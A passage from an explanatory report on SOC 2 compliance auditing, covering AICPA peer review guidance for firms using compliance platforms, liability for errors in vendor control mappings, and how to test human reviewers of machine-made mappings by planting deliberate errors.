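Accountants who inspect other firms' work under the AICPA's peer review programme can compare reports. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* covers instructions from May 2026 for reviewing firms that rely heavily on compliance platforms. The article describes much the same risk as the Delve allegations, though it doesn't mention the company.

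It warns that inspecting one SOC 2 file is often not enough. A reviewer who sees signs of elevated risk, such as unreasonably short timelines, may compare about five engagements led by different partners with one another and with earlier years. If the risk assessments, sample sizes, tests and reports are identical because the firm didn't tailor its work to each client, the engagements do not conform to professional standards. The firm may then have to revise its quality management or pay for an outside review.

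Carl Mayes, the AICPA's vice president for ethics and firm quality, says in the Journal of Accountancy that accountants must remain competent, objective and independent "regardless of the tools used". An auditor who signs a conclusion drafted by software is therefore as responsible for it as for one drafted without software.

The AICPA is also revising the criteria behind the reports, though neither of its two proposals is a finding about Delve. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the public can comment on one draft until 15 January 2027. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) covers the other proposal, which concerns how companies describe their systems.

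The professional rules apply to auditors and don't settle who pays when a company relies on a wrong row in its vendor's crosswalk. Delve says customers are responsible for reviewing and finalizing templates. If a vendor took the same position on mappings, the company would bear the risk of every row it accepted, including rows it couldn't practically check because it lacked the text of the standard. A contract could instead make the vendor responsible for the mapping and the company responsible for its own evidence. Either arrangement is easier to enforce if each row records who made it and who approved it, as NIST recommends for AI-assisted mappings.

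### How well people review machine-made mappings

Human review is the usual safeguard against wrong rows, but its value depends on how many errors reviewers catch. The ontology matching contests and the car vulnerability test provide little evidence on this, because the contests used simulated reviewers and the car test used no reviewers.

DeepDelver's account suggests that skill is only part of the problem. The customer's staff recognized many of the false statements but accepted them because that took one click, while correcting them took days. One anonymous account of one product can't show how common this is. But a mapping tool with an "accept all" button creates a similar temptation, especially when every correction lowers the coverage score and adds a task.

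A company can test its own reviewers by planting errors. In the earlier example, someone could add ten deliberately wrong rows to the 80 the software marked as covered, including some false equivalences with similar wording. If the reviewer finds seven of the ten, they have probably found about 70% of the 12 real errors too, which would leave three or four. This assumes the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. With only ten planted errors, the 95% interval for the reviewer's success rate runs from 35% to 93%, so one to eight real errors could remain.

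Checking 90 rows would take an expert three to four and a half hours, based on Smimite's estimate of two to three minutes per pair. The reviewer should not know which rows are planted. Before choosing a label, the reviewer should write down what B requires that A does not. Someone must then remove the planted rows before anyone uses the table. This review can't find mappings that the tool never proposed, but it can return some of the 12 hidden gaps to the work list.

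Even without planted errors, the number of rows a reviewer rejects is evidence of whether they are checking the table. If a table has an expected precision of 0.85 and the reviewer approves all 80 rows, either the table is much better than expected or the reviewer isn't checking it. Rechecking a random sample of the rows would help show which.
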